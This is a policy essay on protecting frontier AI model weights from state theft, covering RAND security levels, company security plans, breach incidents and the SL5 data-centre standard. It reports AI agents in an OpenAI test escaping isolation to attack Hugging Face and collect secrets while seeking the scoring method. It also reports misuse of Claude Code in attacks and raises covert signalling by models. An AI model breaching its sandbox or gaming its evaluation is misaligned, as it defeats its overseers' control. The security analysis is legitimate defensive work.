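The weakest-link argument gives Anthropic a partial defence, but only while a competitor has a comparable model that a state could steal instead. A developer that believes its model is ahead can't use the argument to excuse protecting that model weakly. If the argument is right, it is a much better reason to hold all the companies to the same security requirement than to wait.

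One of Anthropic's plans goes beyond ASL-3. By the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, the company intends to have completed "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects to find protection against "the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic believes that AI is speeding up its research but has not yet doubled the pace. In one of its tests, models try to diagnose problems that its researchers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, and Model 2 scores 62.8%.

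Under this wording, Anthropic could keep to its plan by completing a research project, even if it learned that the protection it wanted was too expensive or would take another three years. Its weights would then still be at ASL-3 when they became far more valuable. If security takes years to build, the plan needs to require work on it to begin before models have the capabilities that make it necessary.

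The other large developers set out their security plans in frameworks published or revised in 2025. Only Google DeepMind's uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind adds that one developer's precautions are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

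OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field. It does not specify a RAND security level. It calls for independent security audits, but allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Meta's framework restricts a high-risk model to a core research team and calls for protection against hacking. For the most dangerous class, it also says that development should stop, and it calls for security measures only as far as they are technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI set a goal of preventing a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, which corresponds to SL3 at most and does not cover theft by states.

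These promises are hard to compare because the companies tie them to different capabilities and decide for themselves when a model has reached those capabilities. The same dangerous model could require SL2 at one company, an unnumbered "High" standard at another and protection from non-state thieves at a third. A government that wanted a common minimum would have to choose both the security level and the capability that triggers it, since the companies haven't agreed on either.

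The companies control most of the outside checks on them. Anthropic's description of how it implemented ASL-3 includes audits, and the company let the METR tester attack its monitoring. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can order an external review of the August report but had not done so. thezvi recommends that the Trust order one next time. At all five developers, company leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

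### Why they have not gone further

The leading developers are among the richest young companies in the world, so a shortage of money can't fully explain an SL3 grade. *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, cites security experts who blame inadequate security on the expense, the need to stay competitive and the government's limited involvement.

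Slower research is probably the largest drawback of stronger security. Rosen says that to rise above SL3, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit what employees can reach. She warns that these steps would make it slower to adjust and improve models and would have a real economic cost. Researchers on an isolated cluster can't download a software update from the internet or send a puzzling error to an outside AI assistant, and staff have to bring everything in by an approved route. If that adds two days to each five-day experiment, a team completes about 29% fewer experiments in a year.

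Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model, and Thiergart listed whether a company could sell access at all under SL5 as an open question. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have directly answered the complaint about slow research. Anthropic's planned research projects come closest, since cheaper and less disruptive protection would reduce the conflict.

Government methods of controlling staff would be especially disruptive. Thiergart thinks that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strictly compartmentalising information would reduce productivity too much. Frontier developers employ many foreign citizens as technical staff, some of whom they could not easily replace. Moving engineers to a remote site beside a data centre would also be extremely hard, because few of them want to live in the desert. Engineers who dislike the new rules may leave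 for a competitor. Wilkins mentions reports that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI's tents show that a company will accept some of these drawbacks. OpenAI began tightening its rules in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It accused DeepSeek of improperly using distillation to copy its models.

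A company might stop near SL3, even if its managers worry about theft by states, because it would bear the whole cost of SL4 and receive only part of the benefit. Theft by criminals or a commercial rival threatens its revenue. If a foreign intelligence service takes the weights and keeps them secret, the company may lose few customers, and most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

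Competition makes this worse. If a company adopts SL4 and its research slows by a fifth while its rivals change nothing, its next model arrives later, customers move to competitors, and more of the frontier work happens at companies with weaker security. A government requirement for stronger security, which Neuberger demands, would remove much of this problem within one country because every domestic rival would face the same delay. The worry about Chinese developers would remain. Anthropic's reply about cooperation with government and its separate list of measures for the whole industry are at least consistent with wanting a common rule.

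Lack of classified information is a better excuse for some security gaps than for others. Rosen argues that the companies need the government's secret threat assessments and its specialised security experts. A company can't easily defend itself against a method that only intelligence agencies have seen, or know that a foreign service has chosen one of its suppliers as a way in. But RAND built its SL3 controls from a public catalogue, and Thiergart said that SL5 requires coordination between industry and government, "unlike security level four and below". On her view, the companies could do much of the work for SL4 without waiting for the government, although secret warnings would help them decide what to do first.

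## Thefts and breaches at technology companies

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found none as of December 2025. Intruders reached frontier developers and their suppliers during 2026, but no company reported losing weights in the incidents described below. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of such theft but names no stolen model.

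In two cases, model weights leaked after the developer had given them to outsiders, so nobody needed to break in. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. If the thief runs the model in a private data centre, outsiders may never see any sign of it. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. RAND's national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

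The lack of public reports gives little reassurance that no state has stolen a developer's weights. Its value as evidence depends almost entirely on how likely such a theft is to become public, which nobody knows. To use invented numbers, someone might start with a 20% estimate that a theft has happened. If a theft had a 25% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 16%. If the chance were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

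In letters reported on 1 October 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked five AI companies for data on attempts to steal their model weights. The letters are not subpoenas, so the companies don't have to answer. Even full answers would be hard to interpret, because a company that reports no attempts may have had none or may have failed to detect them. A company that reports many failed attempts at least has monitoring that works some of the time.

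### An engineer at Google

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. The files included detailed designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model. The trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

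While still employed at Google, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China promoting the company.

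According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, after it learned that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. The discovery came 19 months after the first upload, and Ding had already downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the remaining counts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for such a serious theft. Ding is appealing, according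 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

The overturned counts suggest that it is hard to judge how often states steal from AI companies. Prosecutors had identified the thief and had his files, business plans and application to a Chinese government talent programme, but they still could not prove that he meant to help the state when he took the files. In a case with less evidence, outsiders may never learn whether a government was behind the theft.

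Ding's method of taking the files would have worked much less well for weights. At a generous estimate of one megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes, which would take less than half an hour to send over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. The 1.65-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 15 days. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect weights far better than the know-how that Ding took.

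### Intrusions at OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

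The public learned of the breach about 15 months after OpenAI's employees did, and only because someone talked to a newspaper. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they made that judgement without the agencies best placed to check it. The stolen discussions would also have been just as useful to a foreign developer no matter who first took them.

Microsoft suffered two intrusions by state-backed groups in 2023. In May, one of them, a Chinese group, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pass as legitimate users and read the email of about two dozen organisations, including US government agencies. One of those agencies noticed about a month later and told Microsoft. When a US government review board published its findings in spring 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

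In late November, the second group, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got in by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second sign-in check. The group read the email of senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and later said that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code.

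Neither group is known to have taken model weights. The breaches still matter here because Anthropic's filing for its share sale, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies it relies on for computing. When Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models, the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* guessed that many attackers weaker than states could now reach the weights. That guess was based partly on Microsoft's reputation and made without inside knowledge of how the weights are protected there. An intruder in a company's email is also still far from reaching its AI servers. Even so, a developer's own security is not enough if its models run on machines that another company's staff and systems protect.

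### Vendors and runaway agents in 2026

In April 2026 outsiders were able to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to a small group of organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a day after Bloomberg first reported the incident.

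Two accounts differ on how unauthorized users got access to Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives Anthropic's version, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes a contractor's employee who let colleagues in. The group reportedly worked out where the model was from information exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. In both versions, the access began with people who had some legitimate access through a supplier.

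The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it exposed Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes, which suggests that its weakness was in detection rather than response. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. The group reportedly kept to harmless tasks such as building websites to avoid attention, as a patient spy would.

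Hackers reached Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers, through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. That is more than the 3.3 terabytes that the large model in the earlier example occupies at two bytes per weight. A frontier developer should watch its outgoing traffic far more closely than a recruitment company does, but the size of a weight file protects it only if someone measures what leaves the network.

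In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in software usually means passwords and access keys.

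METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to METR to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

No one has reported that a foreign state gained anything from this. For the security of weights, what happened inside OpenAI is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that were not trying to sell secrets collected the kind of credentials a thief would look for first, and OpenAI took four days to connect the agents with an attack that was already public. A spy who could influence such agents' goals, or just read what they had collected, would save a great deal of work.

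### What AI adds to attack and defence

The Hugging Face attack was an accident, but states have also used AI in deliberate attacks. Anthropic's share-sale filing describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets worldwide. Only a few attempts succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using the company's own service, which Anthropic could monitor.

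Models have improved since then. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no security staff trying to stop the model, so the result applies more to poorly watched networks than to a developer's best-protected servers. A 30% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, five of them would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

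*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Business systems are normally separate from the servers that hold weights, and the report is not evidence that a thief could have crossed from one to the other. But the speed matters whoever sent the agents, because a security team that reviews its alerts once a day could miss an intrusion this fast until it was over.

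Defenders have the same tools, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start. It first released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to search for flaws in their own software. Anthropic says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026). *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* (Leodex) reports that Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

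The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic itself and counts flaws found. A flaw helps an attacker until the software's owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair. In a better-defined example, Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware reports that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly, so some attackers could probably have found them too.

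The defenders' head start lasts until others have comparable models. Anthropic warned in June that competitors might release such models within 6 to 12 months without similar safety measures. During that time, defenders have to repair their software faster than attackers can learn to find the remaining flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the eventual balance between attack and defence as uncertain, and the incidents of 2026 do not settle it.

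Finding and fixing software flaws helps protect weights against only some of RAND's nine categories of attack. It would not have stopped Ding, who had permission to read the files he took. It also doesn't help a developer whose own code is clean but whose contractor runs a tool that nobody has checked.

### Insiders and suppliers compared with direct hacking

The last column of the table gives the lowest RAND security level meant to stop the kind of attacker involved, assuming the stolen material had been protected as carefully as weights. RAND did not grade these incidents itself, so the levels come from applying its definitions to what is known about each attacker.

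| Incident | Way in | Time before discovery | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee's own access | 19 months | SL3 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outsider's entry to internal messaging | Not public | SL2 if the hacker was working alone, as OpenAI believed |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | A stolen signing key | About a month | SL4 |
| Microsoft, November 2023 | An old test account | About seven weeks | SL4, although a basic sign-in check would have closed this route |
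| Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors at data-labelling companies | Several weeks | SL3 |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI's own AI agents | Nine days, until OpenAI identified its agents | SL3, though RAND's classes fit AI agents poorly |

The outside hackers mostly got email and messages, which a company has to keep connected to the internet. Ding took technical designs, and the contractors were able to use a restricted model. An insider starts with much more access to what a thief wants. He also looks like a colleague doing his job, which may be why Ding's theft took far longer to discover than any of the others whose timing is known.

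The six cases are evidence that some kinds of attack work, but they can't establish how common each kind is. The public hears about insiders partly because prosecutors charge them and courts publish the evidence, whereas a foreign hacker who succeeds without being detected may never appear in any list.

The companies know that intelligence services recruit people as well as hack machines. In the filing covered by CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that someone could take a job there under a false identity and that outsiders could pressure its employees. China has plenty of people for both recruiting and hacking. Mint cites a 2023 FBI assessment that China-backed hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, and one European intelligence agency's estimate that 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state.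 That estimate includes domestic security, so it overstates the number available to spy on AI companies.

Separate projects may not fail independently, because they can share suppliers. Meta was also a customer of Mercor and paused its contracts after the breach, so a theft from one recruitment company affected at least two frontier developers. If a government sets security rules only for developers, it will leave out the data-labelling companies, the cloud hosts and the makers of the free software they all use. A merged project would have fewer contracts to supervise, but it would still need people to label its data and somewhere to run its models.

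Four of the six incidents call for SL3 or lower, and RAND thinks a company could reach SL3 within a year. The other two, both at Microsoft, call for a higher level, though in one of them a state only had to guess a password. Even a state with a large budget will use the cheapest route it can find, so SL3 measures would force it to spend more but could not be relied on to stop it. No public case shows what happens when a state makes stealing a frontier model's weights a top priority and the developer has already closed the easy routes.

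## The SL5 standard for training under attack by a state

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard for a developer that has to keep training and using its model while a state has made stealing the model's weights a top priority. They assume RAND's strongest class of attacker, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their first draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026.

They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025. In her talk *Security* that May, Thiergart said the group had around 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had about 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The authors thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who don't necessarily endorse the text.

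The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to design and construct a building or get a chip maker to add a feature, so the draft covers only what takes years to prepare. It contains 43 security controls in ten families, adapted from the catalogue that RAND used for SL3 and that NIST is using for its AI security guidance. The list is much shorter than RAND's for SL3 because it leaves most of the ordinary measures to later versions, which will start from the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data.

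The long preparation may be the plan's biggest weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The standard is meant mainly for that stage of automation, and its authors expect a developer close to it to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access.

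The SL5 network therefore serves no outside customers. A company that also wanted to sell the model would have to keep a copy on less protected servers, and a thief would target that copy instead. The design suits an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 but does little to protect a model on sale.

### From the fence to the weights

The SL5 standard puts the protected part of a site, which it calls the Red Zone, inside a fence, the building's ordinary access checks and a controlled area. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, as US intelligence agencies require for the rooms where their staff handle the most sensitive secrets. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops a spy from working out what the computers are doing by measuring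 the electricity supply. Staff enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow a colleague in.

The racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Without it, a foreign intelligence service could extract information from the computers' stray emissions. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might learn to send messages by controlling those emissions.

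Every computer on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, and none is connected to an outside network. The network can still cover several sites. For example, a developer could connect its data centre to a shielded office in San Francisco by an encrypted link, using at least two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device would not expose the traffic.

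This network contains a smaller one, the weight enclave, which holds the weights and the machines that need to read them. The developer trains, fine-tunes and runs the model there, and also studies its internal workings there. The enclave runs only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and its AI chips must reject any others. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the highest of five staff grades.

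Hardware at the enclave's boundary also caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap works even if an intruder has beaten every other measure undetected, but it only helps if the weights are much larger than the results that staff need to take out. The draft leaves each developer to set the maximum rate.

The company's own security chief or site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt it when several developers are competing, because a security chief who refuses to certify a site delays the employer's research, and a rival with a less strict one gets ahead.

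### One fine-tuning job

As an example of the effect on research, suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a small set of examples) so that it writes better code for a new chip.

The examples come from outside, so they first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software checks them for adversarial content, such as examples that would teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. People then review what the software has flagged, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so a state could probably get past these checks, which the researcher still has to wait for.

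The researcher writes the training program in the Red Zone. The wider SL5 network allows quick experiments with code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as the code runs in a confined environment, so the researcher can try the program on a less sensitive model. Before the program can run on the protected model, it must be tested and signed, and two people must approve the job.

If the job then crashes on an ordinary cluster, the researcher can open a session on the machine, look for the problem, change a line and start again. The enclave allows no interactive coding, so every fix has to go back through testing and signing. Suppose the program needs ten fixes, each taking 15 minutes. On an ordinary cluster, they would take two and a half hours. If testing and signing add four hours to each fix, the total is 42.5 hours, more than a working week. These figures are invented, since Thiergart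 and colleagues don't estimate the delay, but they illustrate why it would matter so much to find bugs before the program enters the enclave.

Once the job is running, the security measures slow the researcher much less. Scores and sample answers come out through the capped boundary, and the new weights stay inside. If the samples are too large for the cap, software in the enclave can send out only the model's final answers without its long reasoning, but this makes it harder for the researcher to see why the model went wrong.

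The standard would slow some kinds of work much more than others. It is designed to let a model invent experiments and run them on the wider network without a person signing each program, so automated research could stay fairly quick. People who study the model's internal workings have to read the weights, so all their code needs signing. Many of them are trying to find out whether a model is safe, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to do less of that work.

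### What the chips cannot yet do

Confidential computing is meant to keep the data a chip has to read within a small part of the hardware. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, a technical paper on Anthropic's website, explains that this data includes the user's input and the output as well as the weights.

A server has an ordinary processor, the host, which starts jobs and moves data, and AI chips that do most of the arithmetic. In the SL5 design, the host is not trusted with secrets. Each AI chip has a key built in by its maker. Before the chip receives any weights, it uses this key to prove that it is genuine and has started with approved firmware, the basic software that controls it. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host from part of the chip's memory, then decrypts the weights and does the calculation there. It encrypts any data that has to leave before it restores the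 host's access. Chips that work together also encrypt the data they exchange.

Current chips can't yet provide the confidential computing that SL5 requires. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, isolating memory and checking code both depend on a protected area in the host processor, so an attacker who defeats the host's protection could also undermine the AI chip's.

Chip makers also don't design their confidential computing to resist physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about remote hackers, but a state can recruit a technician or intercept a shipment. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever data is readable on the chip, possibly including a mechanism that erases secrets when it detects an intrusion. Until that exists, two-person access and inspections would reduce the risk. They would do little against someone who had altered the chip during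 manufacture, because a back door in the hardware can bypass every other protection.

Even if all code is signed, an attacker who controls the host might run small, approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that copies the weights out. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, the developer could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that no block or combination of blocks leaks data. That avoids waiting for the chip makers but gives the developer's engineers more work.

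Chip makers could take years to add security features, because they have to include them before finalising a design for manufacture. Nevo thinks the US government could shorten the wait by licensing or releasing to industry some of its anti-tampering technology, which it has been reluctant to share. There is demand for this kind of protection. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

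### Who may enter

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, more often at higher levels. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and those above them must also give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

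The rule for entering a Red Zone could be hard to follow. Only people vetted to the highest level may enter without an escort, and someone at that level must stay with everyone else the whole time. Every desk with access to the SL5 network is in a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule means a developer with 500 researchers on that network must either vet all of them to the highest level or have them escorted all day. At one escort for every five researchers, it would need 100 escorts. The standard can still restrict who handles weights, but the highest level would mean much less if hundreds of people held it.

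Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough. A company may use only sources legally open to it, while a foreign intelligence service can use a state's resources to fabricate a person's background. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers, and list the choice among these as an open question.

State law can make even a private check difficult. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* uses California as its main example, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. An employer there who buys an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. A spy could use these rights to learn what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage,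 told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

Excluding foreigners would be a crude way to avoid the problem. Just Security cites a July 2023 figure that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. Anthropic briefly shut out its foreign employees in June 2026, after the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic also suspended both models worldwide because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

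A week before that letter, a presidential memorandum had offered willing AI companies help with securing their most advanced models, including vetting. Just Security argues that government vetting could get round the Californian difficulty, because the government could keep its findings secret and only advise the company whether to grant access. Government vetting could also be more useful with five developers than with one, because a company that rejects a suspicious applicant may have no lawful way to warn its rivals, while an agency that vets for all of them would recognise the name. The companies would have to trust that agency with a great deal of power over whom they employ.

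### Training in more than one place

Each weight enclave must fit in a single facility, and the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves. To move more data than the outgoing cap allows, a developer's staff must carry it on encrypted disks.

This could rule out training one model in several data centres. In the usual method, groups of chips each process part of the training data, then combine their updates to the model before the next step. The main difficulty is the frequency of these exchanges rather than their size. For the large model in the earlier example, a full set of updates would be about 3.3 terabytes, which a courier could carry in a bag. But with one exchange per step and one courier trip per day, a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 274 years.

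Developers would need methods in which each site does far more work between exchanges. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, with sites exchanging updates on disks once a day. They are also unsure whether the ban is necessary. They propose it because they doubt that even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state, and they could relax it if the devices turn out to be enough.

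The ban weakens one of the attractions of a merger. Under this standard, a single project that took over five companies' data centres could not join them into one training system. It could use them for separate experiments and for running finished models, but its largest training run would need one very large site. That site would take years to build, and a rival state could easily identify it as a target.

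### If the encryption weakens

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could solve some of the mathematical problems that present methods rely on. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The official who spoke about the warning didn't name the companies, and nobody has said publicly which systems are affected or how badly.

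Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack fell far short of breaking either one, and the NSA still tells agencies to adopt these standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* (2026) reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run, and that several experts advised organisations to keep migrating but to make their systems easy to change again.

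A serious weakness in encryption would affect some of the SL5 standard's protections more than others. The air gap, the walls and the cap on outgoing data would still work, because none of them depends on a mathematical problem being hard. The encrypted links between sites are more exposed. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The standard requires two encryption devices from different makers, but this would not help if both used the same broken method.

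Someone who recorded that traffic and decrypted it years later would get code, messages and experimental results, but probably not a full set of weights, because the weights travel on disks. This makes the ban on connecting enclaves look more sensible than it does when considering training alone. A thief who copied a disk would also have to wait for a way to read it, while the model became older.

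A flaw in digital signatures would be worse, because a spy could exploit it while the model was still at the frontier. The enclave's chips accept firmware signed by the manufacturer and programs signed by the developer. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature and load the forged firmware onto a chip could turn off its memory isolation, proof of identity and encryption. The attacker would still have to get the firmware into an air-gapped building, perhaps through a supplier's update, and then get the weights out past the cap.

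Replacing a broken signature method in a chip may also be impossible. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* (2026) lists firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys that a chip's other checks depend on, among the components that owners may be unable to update after purchase. The SL5 design depends on both. The NSA warns that buyers who choose the wrong equipment may have to replace it. From 1 January 2027, US agencies buying new equipment for national security systems must choose quantum-resistant methods, but a private developer's data centre doesn't normally count as such a system. The March draft specifies how rigorously a laboratory must have tested the encryption devices between sites, but it doesn't mention quantum resistance.

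A developer ordering chips for 2028 must therefore decide whether to use keys that nobody can alter. Such keys protect the chip from an intruder, but they also prevent the owner from changing the cryptographic method if it fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to swap methods as the real measure of readiness. The task force will need to find a way to let the owner swap methods without letting an attacker do so.

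### Nevo's national sprint

Thiergart and colleagues would leave developers to build and run SL5 sites, with government help where private methods fall short. Nevo wants the government to lead, with the White House coordinating a two- to three-year sprint on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security services. Like the task force, he wants the country to have SL5 available before anyone decides whether to require it.

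Nevo's plan covers software in more detail than the first SL5 draft. The leading developers may have up to billions of lines of code, far more than people can check by hand. The NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would teach developers to audit that code, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure parts automatically and to prove that critical parts do what they should. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with secret software flaws, break-ins and deception. A private testing firm can't imitate all of these attacks. The results would be far better evidence of security than a certificate from the developer's own security chief.

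Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the strongest states. He would start with a study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted, followed by small pilot sites that run finished models but do no pre-training, and then full-scale sites. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The task force has also begun with prototypes. MATS, a research training programme, says that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

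The pilot sites would also serve as emergency shelters for models that turned out to be critical only after training. But if a developer had trained such a model at SL3, a state might have copied the weights months before they were moved. The task force's plan to activate SL5 within six months has the same weakness, since a foreign intelligence service that heard about the decision would have every reason to steal the weights before the deadline.

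### Five sites or one

If five developers each followed the standard, they would not have to invent everything five times.

| Part of the design | What five developers could share | What each would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The secure design, if they buy from the same maker | Inspect samples, install the chips and manage its own keys |
| Software | Audit tools, safer components and methods of proof | Test and sign its own programs |
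| Incoming data | Research on detecting adversarial content | Run a staging area and review what the software flags |
| Staff | A government vetting service and warnings about spies | Monitor its staff and provide escorts |
| Buildings | Plans, shielding specifications and lessons from pilots | Build and guard each Red Zone |
| Testing | One elite government team | Repair what the team finds |

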